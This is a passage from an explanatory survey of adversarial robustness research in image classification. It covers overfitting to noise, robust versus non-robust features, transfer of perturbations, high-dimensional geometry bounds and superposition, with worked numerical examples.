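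The second model belongs to the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which a network is so wide that its weights hardly move during training and a linear approximation around the starting weights describes it well. If the activation function is even, meaning it gives the same output for *z* and −*z*, the sensitivity is at most of order √(*nd*/*p*), so the model becomes robust once it has enough parameters. Two models of the same size, fitted to the same data, can therefore differ greatly in robustness because of their architecture.

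### A steep function with low ordinary error

The following example, a simple case of the setting Hao and Zhang studied, shows how a linear model's adversarial error can grow without limit while its ordinary error goes to zero.

Suppose the true value depends on one strong input, and there are also a million weak, irrelevant inputs, each with a variance of one millionth. There are 10,000 training examples, whose targets have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The weak inputs of each example form a pattern with a length of about √(1,000,000 × 0.000001) = 1, and patterns from different examples are almost at right angles. To fit the noise in one target, the exact fit with the smallest weights multiplies that example's pattern by the noise and adds the result to the weights.

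- On a fresh input, the weak pattern overlaps with each stored pattern by only about 0.001, with a random sign. The 10,000 overlaps mostly cancel, and the typical error is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1.
- An attacker can move the input along the sum of all the stored corrections. That sum has a length of about √10,000 = 100, so a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the output by 10.

Hao and Zhang say their result disproves a natural guess based on the law of robustness, that larger models which overfit benignly should also be more robust. The result doesn't contradict the law itself, because a linear model has one parameter per input. Bombari and colleagues point out that *p* therefore equals *d*, so √(*nd*/*p*) is always √*n*. For the weak inputs in the example, √*n* is 100, and adding more weak inputs would not lower it.

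One remedy is ridge regression, which penalizes large weights so that the model no longer fits every target. Hao and Zhang prove that for some data, every penalty strength either makes the ordinary error far worse than that of the exact fit or still lets the adversarial error grow without limit. This happens when the useful information decreases gradually from the strong inputs to the weak ones. If all the useful information is in a few strong inputs, as in the example, a developer can drop the other inputs.

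### Training past the noise level

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* gives a lower bound on the adversarial error of every method that fits the training data exactly, not only linear models. The bound includes the expected square of the largest noise value among the training examples within the attacker's reach, because the attacker can move the input to that example, as with a memorised wrong label. With normally distributed noise, the largest of 100 values is typically about 2.7 standard deviations from zero, and the largest of 10,000 about 4. More data therefore increases the largest noise value within reach. If the model is allowed to miss each target by some margin, only the noise beyond that margin counts towards the bound.

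Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied how stopping time affects adversarial error in the NTK regime. If training stops at the right time, the adversarial error shrinks at the best rate any method can achieve. If training continues until the network fits the noise, then for a perturbation budget *r* the adversarial error is at least a constant times log(*nr*<sup>*d*</sup>), where *nr*<sup>*d*</sup> is roughly proportional to the number of training examples within distance *r* of an input. The same lower bound applies to a method that other researchers had designed to overfit benignly by fitting the noise with very narrow spikes.

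Hou and colleagues computed the adversarial error over time for artificial data with one and five inputs and for a medical dataset with ten. In all three cases the error first fell and then rose. The rise was drastic with one input, while in the other two cases the error levelled off at a high value. They also trained an actual network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy points. When they stopped training early, the network gave a smooth curve close to the true function. By the end of training, the curve had sharp peaks at the noisy points.

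These results depend on close neighbours, so they are hard to apply to images. Hou and colleagues keep the number of dimensions fixed while the dataset grows. With 50,000 examples, a budget of 0.5 and only 16 input dimensions, *nr*<sup>*d*</sup> is below 1, and the logarithm gives no useful limit. The linear example doesn't need neighbours, so it is the better model of how noise could matter for images, but real networks may not behave like linear models.

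### Interpolation without noise

Fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even when the data contain no noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied linear regression with noiseless targets and more input variables than training examples. They allowed only perturbations that leave the true value unchanged.

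Let the true weights form a vector of length 1. With half as many examples as inputs, the data determine only part of this vector. The smallest exact fit typically has a component of length 0.5 in the true direction, and another of length 0.5 at right angles to it, where the true function is flat. If *a* is the shortfall in the true direction, *b* the length of the sideways component and ε the budget, then

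$$\text{adversarial error}=a^2+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,b^2+\sqrt{\tfrac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,b^2\,(a^2+b^2)}.$$

At a budget of zero, the error is *a*² + *b*². An attacker gains only from *b*, so as the budget grows, it becomes worth accepting a larger shortfall to get a smaller sideways component. A crude way to do this is to multiply all the weights by 3/4. The model then misses every training target by a quarter, and its ordinary error rises from 0.50 to 0.53, but for ε = 0.4 its adversarial error falls from about 0.77 to 0.73. Donhauser and colleagues prove that ridge regression has the same kind of advantage, and that this advantage also occurs in a linear classifier with adversarial training. In their experiment on MNIST images of 1s and 3s, with doubtful examples removed, networks whose training was stopped early were more robust than networks trained to the end.

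This is compatible with Hao and Zhang's finding that an exact fit to noiseless data stays robust, because their standard is weaker and only requires the adversarial error to stay bounded. The noiseless fit in the example meets that standard. Its weights have a length of about 0.71, so it is less steep than the true function, but it slopes in a direction where it should be flat. A lack of data therefore reduces robustness somewhat without making the learned function too steep, whereas noise can make it arbitrarily steep. Early stopping helps in both cases, so an improvement from early stopping does not by itself show that fitted noise was the cause.

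## The view that attacks exploit real but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of the patterns attackers use are worth learning, at least if the goal is accuracy. Accounts based on fitted noise, by contrast, treat them as patterns the model should never have learned. Photographs contain faint patterns that help to tell horses from donkeys in new pictures as well as in the training set. These patterns look like noise to people, but ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses them just as it uses ears and tails. An attack that swaps one class's faint pattern for another's works because the network relies on patterns that usually give it the right answer.

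If this view is right, better labels and more data would not be enough to remove the weakness. Developers would have to train the network to rely less on the fragile patterns, which could reduce its accuracy.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call any function that turns an input into a number a feature. One feature might measure how furry an image is. They consider two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and scale each feature *f* so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution *D*. Their definitions are:

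- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label at least this strongly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\geq\rho.$$

- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change to each input. With Δ(*x*) as the set of permitted perturbations,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma.$$

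- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

The classifier in this framework computes a weighted sum of its features and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Ordinary training sets the weights only by how useful the features are. Adversarial training discourages the classifier from using non-robust features, because an attack makes them favour the wrong class.

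*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives a definition for more than two classes, in which a feature is non-robust only if the perturbation makes it correlate with a different class.

The definitions cover more than Ilyas and colleagues intend. Suppose a feature adds together the length of an animal's ears and a faint pattern that has nothing to do with the label. The sum predicts the label because of the ears, and an attacker can reverse the prediction by changing the faint pattern. A model that has fitted noise in irrelevant inputs produces an output of this kind, which also counts as a feature. So the definitions alone do not separate real but fragile patterns from memorised noise. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their experiments to separate the two.

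### Ten thousand weak inputs

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case in which many weak inputs together predict the class accurately. Suppose each example has 10,000 independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 for horses and −0.03 for donkeys. The sign of a single input gives the right class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. For a horse, the average has a mean of 0.03, which is three standard deviations above zero, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

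Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 from every input of a horse lowers the mean to −0.03, which gives exactly the distribution for donkeys. The average then has the right sign only about 0.1% of the time, although no input changes by more than 6% of its standard deviation. In terms of the definitions, the average (scaled to variance 1) has a correlation of about 0.95 with the label, and the attack changes this to about −0.95.

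The weights in this example come from a real difference between horses and donkeys, and a classifier trained on unlimited, correctly labelled data would still use them. Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum was just as easy to overturn, but they took its weights as given.

### The price of ignoring the weak inputs

Tsipras and colleagues add one strong input that matches the label with probability *p*, say 95%. They prove that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

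$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

if the attacker can change each input by twice the weak inputs' mean. With *p* = 0.95, an ordinary accuracy of 99% limits the accuracy under attack to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%.

The strong input is wrong in 5% of examples. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors on at most 1% of all examples, so it must get at least four fifths of that 5% right. It can only do this by following the weak inputs when they conflict with the strong one. An attacker can take an ordinary horse, whose strong input is correct, and shift only its weak inputs. The result looks exactly like a donkey whose strong input is wrong, so the classifier calls it a donkey at least 80% of the time. Under this attack, the classifier therefore gets at most 20% of ordinary examples right. Ordinary examples make up 95% of the total, so this is at most 19% of all examples.

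A classifier that uses only the strong input is 95% accurate with or without an attack. For a common type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training produces this classifier, while ordinary training produces one that is over 99% accurate on ordinary examples and under 1% accurate on attacked ones. The proof requires the weak inputs to be slightly stronger, with a mean of at least 0.04 in this example.

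They saw something similar with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave such pixels none. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the better-correlated pixels was robust, and including more pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. They note, however, that with a limited training set some weak correlations could come from noise. The result therefore doesn't show how many of the fragile pixels carried real information.

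### Fragility depends on the norm

In their mathematical model, Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to a mismatch between how the attacker measures distance and how the data naturally vary. The model has two classes of normally distributed inputs, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary.

Suppose there are two independent inputs. The large one has mean ±2 and standard deviation 1, and the small one has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. Both means are two standard deviations from zero, so the inputs are equally good predictors. The most accurate classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 2 and 40. It is right 99.8% of the time, but an attacker who can move the inputs a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2 can reduce that to about 50%, almost entirely by changing the small input.

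For a slightly simplified form of adversarial training and small budgets, Ilyas and colleagues prove that the classifier learns the true means but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. For λ = 25, the learned variance of the large input is 1.08 instead of 1, and that of the small input is 0.051 instead of 0.0025. The weights become 1.85 and 1.95. Ordinary accuracy falls to 98.2%, but accuracy under the same attack rises to about 96.5%.

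The small input carries as much information as the large one. It is fragile only because a change of 0.2 counts as equally small for both under the budget. Ilyas and colleagues regard adversarial examples as a human-centred phenomenon because people choose the norm to match the changes they consider negligible.

### A training set built from robust features

To test whether the data cause the weakness in real networks, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody can list these features, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

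1. They trained a network adversarially with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so spreading this budget evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by about 0.009.
2. For each training image, say a horse, they picked another training image at random as a starting point.
3. They adjusted the starting image in 1,000 small gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the horse just before the network's last layer.
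4. They labelled the result "horse" and added it to a new training set.
5. They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

The starting image also contains faint patterns, but they do not help to predict the new label because the image's class was random. Only the features that the robust network uses should still help to predict that label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

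| Training images | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy at budget 0.25 | Accuracy at budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered by a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered by an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on images from the robust filter produced a network that was right nearly half of the time under attack at the smaller budget. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, hardly changed this figure. The new set keeps every original label, including any wrong ones, so the gain did not come from correcting labels.

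The network was still much less robust than the filter, partly because the new images differ from ordinary photographs. At a budget of 0.25, the network was right on 62.49% of test images that had gone through the same filter and 48.27% of the originals. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure also resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They changed only the training images, and networks of other designs gave the same results, so the images did not merely encode one network's weights. But the images could still have passed on some of the filter's robustness in another way.

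Elimadi suggests that adversarial training drops non-robust features because each feature the attacker can flip adds to the loss, and because these features interfere more with others in superposition.

### Training on perturbed images with the target's label

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that all look wrongly labelled, or nearly all:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
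2. For each image they chose a target class. In one version they drew it at random from all the classes, and in another they always took the next class in the list, so that every frog became a "horse" and every horse a "ship".
3. They ran projected gradient descent for 100 steps, within a Euclidean budget of 0.5, to make the network give the target class.
4. They saved the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
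5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone, then tested it on unmodified test images with their true labels.

They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs of animals into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and fish. Its images are larger, and the budget was 3.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
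|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% and 11%. In the next-class version, the pictures labelled "horse" all look like frogs to a person. But a network trained on that version recognised many real horses, so it must have learned about horses from the perturbations.

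The 43.7% is the stronger evidence, even though it is lower, because learning from the visible shapes would have reduced it. With the next class as the target, a network that followed those shapes would label every real frog a horse. With random targets, the shapes are nearly useless for predicting the label, but a little visible information can leak through and inflate the score.

In a further check, the researchers made the next-class perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies less on non-robust features. The new network scored 5.8% on the true test labels and 65.5% when they replaced each label with the next class, so it had mostly learned to give images the label after the correct one, such as "horse" for a frog. A network trained on perturbations from the ordinary network scored only 16.2% on the shifted labels. It could have learned its training labels from either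 the visible objects or the faint patterns, and it relied more on the patterns.

### Why memorised noise does not explain the result

Suppose perturbations worked only by moving an image towards memorised mistakes. To get a frog classified as a "horse", the attack might then add traces of one frog photograph mislabelled "horse". A network trained on many such images would learn to associate those traces with "horse". Real horses in the test set don't have them, so the network should do no better than guessing. The same holds if the attack exploits accidental correlations in one training sample, because these do not recur in new photographs.

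The patterns also helped networks classify CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images. The networks trained on random targets scored 55% on it, and those trained on next-class targets scored 44%. Repeated use of the standard test set is therefore unlikely to explain why the patterns help. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, concludes that the features behind the sensitivity cannot come only from overfitting to noise in one training set.

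But the experiment doesn't rule out memorised noise as a contributing cause. It shows only that perturbations contain some information that carries over to new images. They could also contain much that does not, and a new network trained on them would gain nothing from that part. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can arise in other ways, and cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples from which a network can learn nothing about new images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". Researchers also disagree about whether the patterns that do carry over exist in the world or only in the datasets.

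Fragile patterns can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary networks.

### Why perturbations transfer

Ilyas and colleagues use shared patterns to explain why perturbations made for one network often fool another. Two networks trained on the same kind of data tend to learn the same fragile features, so an attack that reverses them will affect both networks.

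The 10,000 weak inputs show how real but fragile patterns differ from fitted noise. Suppose two classifiers estimate the class difference in each input from separate samples of 10,000 examples. The true difference is 0.03 and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.01, so each classifier gets the sign right for about 99.9% of inputs. An attack on one classifier therefore shifts almost every input in a direction that also harms the other. If the inputs had no true relation to the class, each classifier's weights would come from chance variation in its own sample. The signs would agree for only about half of the inputs, and the attack's effects on the other classifier would mostly cancel.

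To test the explanation on real networks, Ilyas and colleagues made next-class training images by attacking a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and trained networks of five designs on them. The designs that then scored higher on ordinary test images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after normal training. This fits the idea that some designs learn the same fragile features as the ResNet-50 more readily than others. But five designs are a small sample, and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 could produce both effects. Nakkiran's construction adds some support, because his perturbations don't transfer and a new network doesn't learn to classify from them.

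*Feature Purification* (2020) points out that earlier theories did not explain transfer in terms of what a network's hidden layers learn, and offers a first mathematical explanation for certain networks.

### Theory of learning from perturbations

The experiments leave open how a faint perturbation on one image can hold so much information about a class. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, answer this for a network with one hidden layer and two classes. They assume that the training images *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*N*</sub> are nearly at right angles to each other and that training goes on indefinitely. By an earlier theorem, the network's answer for a new input *z* is then the sign of

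$$F(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle,$$

where the λ<sub>*n*</sub> are positive weights and ⟨*x*<sub>*n*</sub>, *z*⟩ measures the overlap between *z* and a training image. The network in effect compares the new input with every training image, counting horses for one answer and donkeys for the other.

The most damaging perturbation of size ε towards a target label *y*′ is therefore

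$$\varepsilon\,y'\,\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\lVert\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\big\rVert}.$$

If horses are the positive class and the target is "horse", the perturbation is a faint mixture of all the training images of horses minus all the training images of donkeys. It looks like noise because it blends so many images.

A new network is then trained on the perturbed images, with randomly chosen targets as labels. Each image affects the new network in proportion to its label *y*′. The visible content of the images is unrelated to *y*′, so its contributions vary in sign and mostly cancel. Each perturbation already contains a factor *y*′, and *y*′ × *y*′ is always 1, so all the perturbations push the new network towards *F*. For a test input that overlaps slightly with many training images, the effect of the perturbations relative to that of the visible content grows roughly as √*N*.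 The perturbations can fail to dominate when the input closely resembles a few training images and has little in common with the rest.

Kumano and colleagues also repeated the experiment, excluding the true class from the random targets. On CIFAR-10, the new network scored 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with the next class as the target. When the perturbations changed only a few pixels, it scored 54.9% and 16.8% respectively. When they added perturbations to random noise instead of photographs, networks for MNIST scored about 28% to 33%, while those for CIFAR-10 performed at chance level.

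The theory allows only much smaller perturbations than researchers normally use. Results for very simple data may also fail to carry over to more complex data, as happened in a similar case. In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020), a classifier reaches perfect test accuracy even though an arbitrarily strong attacker has made almost all its training data look mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10.

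Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drop the assumptions about the data and allow perturbations of any size. Instead they assume a network so wide that its weights barely move during training. A perturbation is then still a weighted sum of the training images, plus a small remainder. They prove that the new network very probably gives the same answer as the attacked one on any input for which simplified versions of the two networks' scores have the same sign and are both far enough from zero. More input dimensions and larger perturbations make these conditions easier to meet. The required width grows with the square of the number of input dimensions, which is already 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image before other factors are included. In the experiments on artificial data, however, about 100 hidden units were enough.

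Neither theory requires the attacked network to have learned real patterns. In one experiment for the first of these papers, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on random inputs with coin-toss labels, so it could learn only noise. They then added adversarial perturbations made against that network to new random inputs, and trained a second network on the results. With 10,000 input dimensions and 10,000 perturbed inputs, the second network gave 99% of the original random inputs their coin-toss labels, compared with 50% without the perturbations. Perturbations can thus transfer memorised noise as well as real patterns. The evidence that ordinary image networks use real patterns comes from the scores on new photographs, which a network could not achieve by learning transferred noise.

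## The view that clean data would not prevent adversarial examples

A classifier trained to tell horses from donkeys could be vulnerable to adversarial examples even if its photographs had no wrong labels, agency tags or scanner marks. Many tiny changes to the input can add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated with a sum of 10,000 weighted inputs. Later work gives two more reasons to expect such vulnerability. In spaces with many dimensions, very rare errors can lie close to almost every input, and if a network's features are in superposition, an attacker can combine small changes to unrelated features.

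### Why rare errors can be close to almost everything

On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the plane of the equator, so it is far from most places. On a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts at a height of only about 0.10.

The reason is that the squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. The height above the equator is one of these coordinates, and it roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.045, so 1% of points have a height above 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10. Almost the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, an effect called concentration of measure. A random point has only a 1% chance of landing in the cap, but it typically has to move only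 about 0.1 to get there.

Now let the cap be the set *E* of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The errors could form some other shape, but a classical isoperimetric inequality implies that no other set with the same share of the surface is further from a random point on average. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, use this to limit the average distance *d*(*E*) from a random point to the nearest error:

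$$d(E)\leq O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Here *n* is the number of dimensions and *p* is the accuracy, which must be at least 50%. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share *p* of the values below it. For an accuracy of 99%, it is 2.33.

The bound holds for any model and any training data. Correcting wrong labels can loosen it only by raising accuracy. Reducing errors from one in a hundred to one in a million raises Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) from 2.33 to 4.75, which only about doubles the permitted distance.

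### Two spheres and no faulty data

Gilmer and colleagues tested this view on artificial data that contained no outliers, noise or artefacts. Points in 500 dimensions belonged to one class if they lay on a sphere of radius 1, and to the other if they lay on a sphere of radius 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points, then tested it on 20 million more and found no errors.

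They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, moving each point back onto its sphere after every step so that its true class could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors an average of 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. By the cap formula, a classifier that is wrong on one point in ten million could have its errors about 0.23 away on average, so this network's errors were somewhat closer than they had to be.

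The match was closer for models that made enough errors to count. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models of three designs on different amounts of data, and the average distance was always near the theoretical limit for the observed error rate. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed the same curve as a much simpler one.

The simplest design also shows how errors can be so rare and still exist. Its boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid,

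$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1,$$

where the *z*<sub>*i*</sub> are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and training determines the α<sub>*i*</sub>. The network makes no errors only if every α<sub>*i*</sub> lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. On a typical point of the inner sphere, each *z*<sub>*i*</sub>² is around 1/500, so the sum comes out near the average of the α<sub>*i*</sub>. If the average is 0.8 and one α<sub>*i*</sub> is 1.2, almost every point still gets a sum near 0.8 and the right answer. But a point far enough along that one axis gets a sum above 1 and the wrong answer. After training on a million examples, more than 300 of the 500 values were outside the permitted range, and 20 million test points still revealed no errors.

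With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the same network learned values all within the range and had no adversarial examples. So clean data alone did not prevent adversarial examples in this case, but enough of it did when the architecture was suitable. The training objective also mattered. When the researchers started from an error-free solution, further training lowered the average loss, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

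The theorem depends on a sphere being equally wide in every direction, but MNIST digits vary far more in a few directions than in the rest. Gilmer and colleagues cut off 1% of the digits along the direction of greatest variation and calculated that, if these were a classifier's only errors, the average distance to an error would be 6.59. A real network with a test error of 0.7% had errors about 1.3 away. Given the geometry of MNIST and its test error, the network could have been much more robust, so something else must explain why the errors were so close.

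### What errors under random noise predict

Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural photographs, so the sphere theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues avoid this problem in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* by studying noisy copies of a single image. They add the noise themselves, so they know the distribution of the copies.

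Suppose the boundary near a horse photograph is flat and lies at a distance *d*. Random noise changes the image in many directions at once, but only the component at right angles to the boundary can take the image across it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ per value, this component also has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixels there are. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, then

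$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, which is about 170 times the distance. Such noise causes an error once in a hundred attempts, while a perturbation just over 0.23 long in the right direction causes one every time. If an attacker spreads this perturbation evenly over the image, each value changes by about 0.0006, less than a sixth of one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the same noise has a length of about 5.5, or 24 times the distance.

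A network's boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave an error rate of 1% and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most images came close to the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the boundary with that class is 0.246 away, and an attack reached it at 0.189. The formula treats each boundary separately, and an attack that could choose any wrong label reached "indri" at a distance of only 0.024. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted.

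Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that applies whether or not the error boundary is flat. For a given error rate in Gaussian noise, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is greatest when the boundary is flat. If a model gets 1% of the copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies must therefore be within 0.23 of an error. To raise this median distance to 1, developers would have to reduce the error rate in that noise below about 10<sup>−23</sup>.

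But the theorem applies only to noisy copies of the photograph. The evidence for the original is that the measured boundaries behaved much as flat ones would. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was no more accurate on noisy images, which could not have happened if its boundaries were flat.

The relation also leaves open why the networks make errors in noise, since the geometry works the same way whatever the cause. Ford and colleagues note that networks are distinctly worse than people at classifying noisy images. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. These networks learned from standard datasets, so memorised wrong labels may have contributed to the errors.

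### The assumptions behind impossibility results

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give conditions under which no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. They treat an image with *n* pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. Consider a class, say "horse", to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let *U* be the highest density of horse images anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread. For a Euclidean budget ε, the probability that a random horse image either gets a wrong answer or has an adversarial example is at least

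$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The points that the classifier does not label "horse" fill at least half of the cube. In many dimensions, extending any set that large by a small distance makes it cover nearly the whole cube, which leaves very little volume where a horse image would be safe. Horse images can still be safe if they are packed densely into that small volume, and *U* accounts for this.

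If the images are evenly spread, *U* is 1, and the formula guarantees that a budget ε of 1 is enough for more than 99.9% of them. But neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be similar, which makes *U* enormous. Suppose an image has 784 pixels in 392 neighbouring pairs, and the two pixels in each pair always differ by less than 0.05. Each pair then takes only about a tenth of its possible combinations of values, so *U* is at least 10<sup>396</sup>. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 12. Two unrelated images of this kind are typically only about 11.4 apart, so an attacker with that budget could typically replace the whole picture with an unrelated one.

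Shafahi and colleagues also show that high dimensionality alone does not cause the weakness. They enlarged MNIST by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles both the Euclidean norm of the images and the size of the perturbation guaranteed to fool every classifier, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the images. Networks with ordinary training did become more vulnerable on the enlarged images, but the researchers attribute that to the training.

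Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). Networks trained on the photographs were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that the photographs are more varied and less densely packed, which lowers the limits on robustness. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate those limits for real images, because their distribution is unknown.

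Other results make different assumptions. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes theories that assume some test error and concentrated classes from bounds that hold even when the test error is zero. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) proves a bound for the space of all possible images, so it needs no assumptions about photographs. But nearly all points in that space look like static, and a classifier could be fragile there and robust on photographs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so their sensitivity cannot come from faulty examples. But they also have no useful accuracy, so the result does not explain why trained networks remain fragile.

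A common reply to the impossibility results is that people do better. A theorem about every possible classifier also covers a person who names the animal in a picture. If people still give the right answer after any change within a small perturbation budget, then a robust way of classifying photographs exists at that budget, and the theorem's conditions can't all hold.

Some artificial classifiers also do better. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a robust method for the two spheres, where the usual training methods struggle. Random points on a sphere in many dimensions are almost all the same distance apart, about 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one if its radius is 1.3. The method links points if the distance between them is below a threshold slightly above 1.41, which joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer ones isolated.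 A small perturbation hardly changes these distances. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep-learning theory, calls the sphere result a warning about geometry and says it is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### How overlapping features add up

The superposition account concerns directions inside the network. In a simple model of a layer, each feature has a direction *v*<sub>*i*</sub> of length 1, and the layer's activations are the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength *a*<sub>*i*</sub>. The next layer reads feature *j* by measuring how far the activations extend along *v*<sub>*j*</sub>:

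$$v_j\cdot\sum_i a_i v_i=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The last term is interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but that is impossible with more features than dimensions.

If a network represents 100 features as directions in a 20-dimensional space, the squared overlaps between one feature and the other 99 add up to at least 4 on average, however the directions are arranged. If the overlaps are all the same size, each is about 0.2, so one feature at full strength (1) shifts the reading of another by about 0.2. Only a few features are active on ordinary inputs, so the network can learn to filter out this interference by subtracting a fixed amount, say 0.5, from each reading and ignoring any result below zero.

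An attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in ordinary data. Changing each of the other 99 features by 0.05, always in the direction that raises the target's reading, adds 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1, to that reading. The target feature then registers as fully active, although the attacker has not changed it. With randomly chosen directions, the typical effect would be only about 0.1. As in the linear example, many small effects add up, but here they come from features that may be unrelated to the target. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why perturbations look like noise, and add that an attacker can exploit the overlaps again at each layer.

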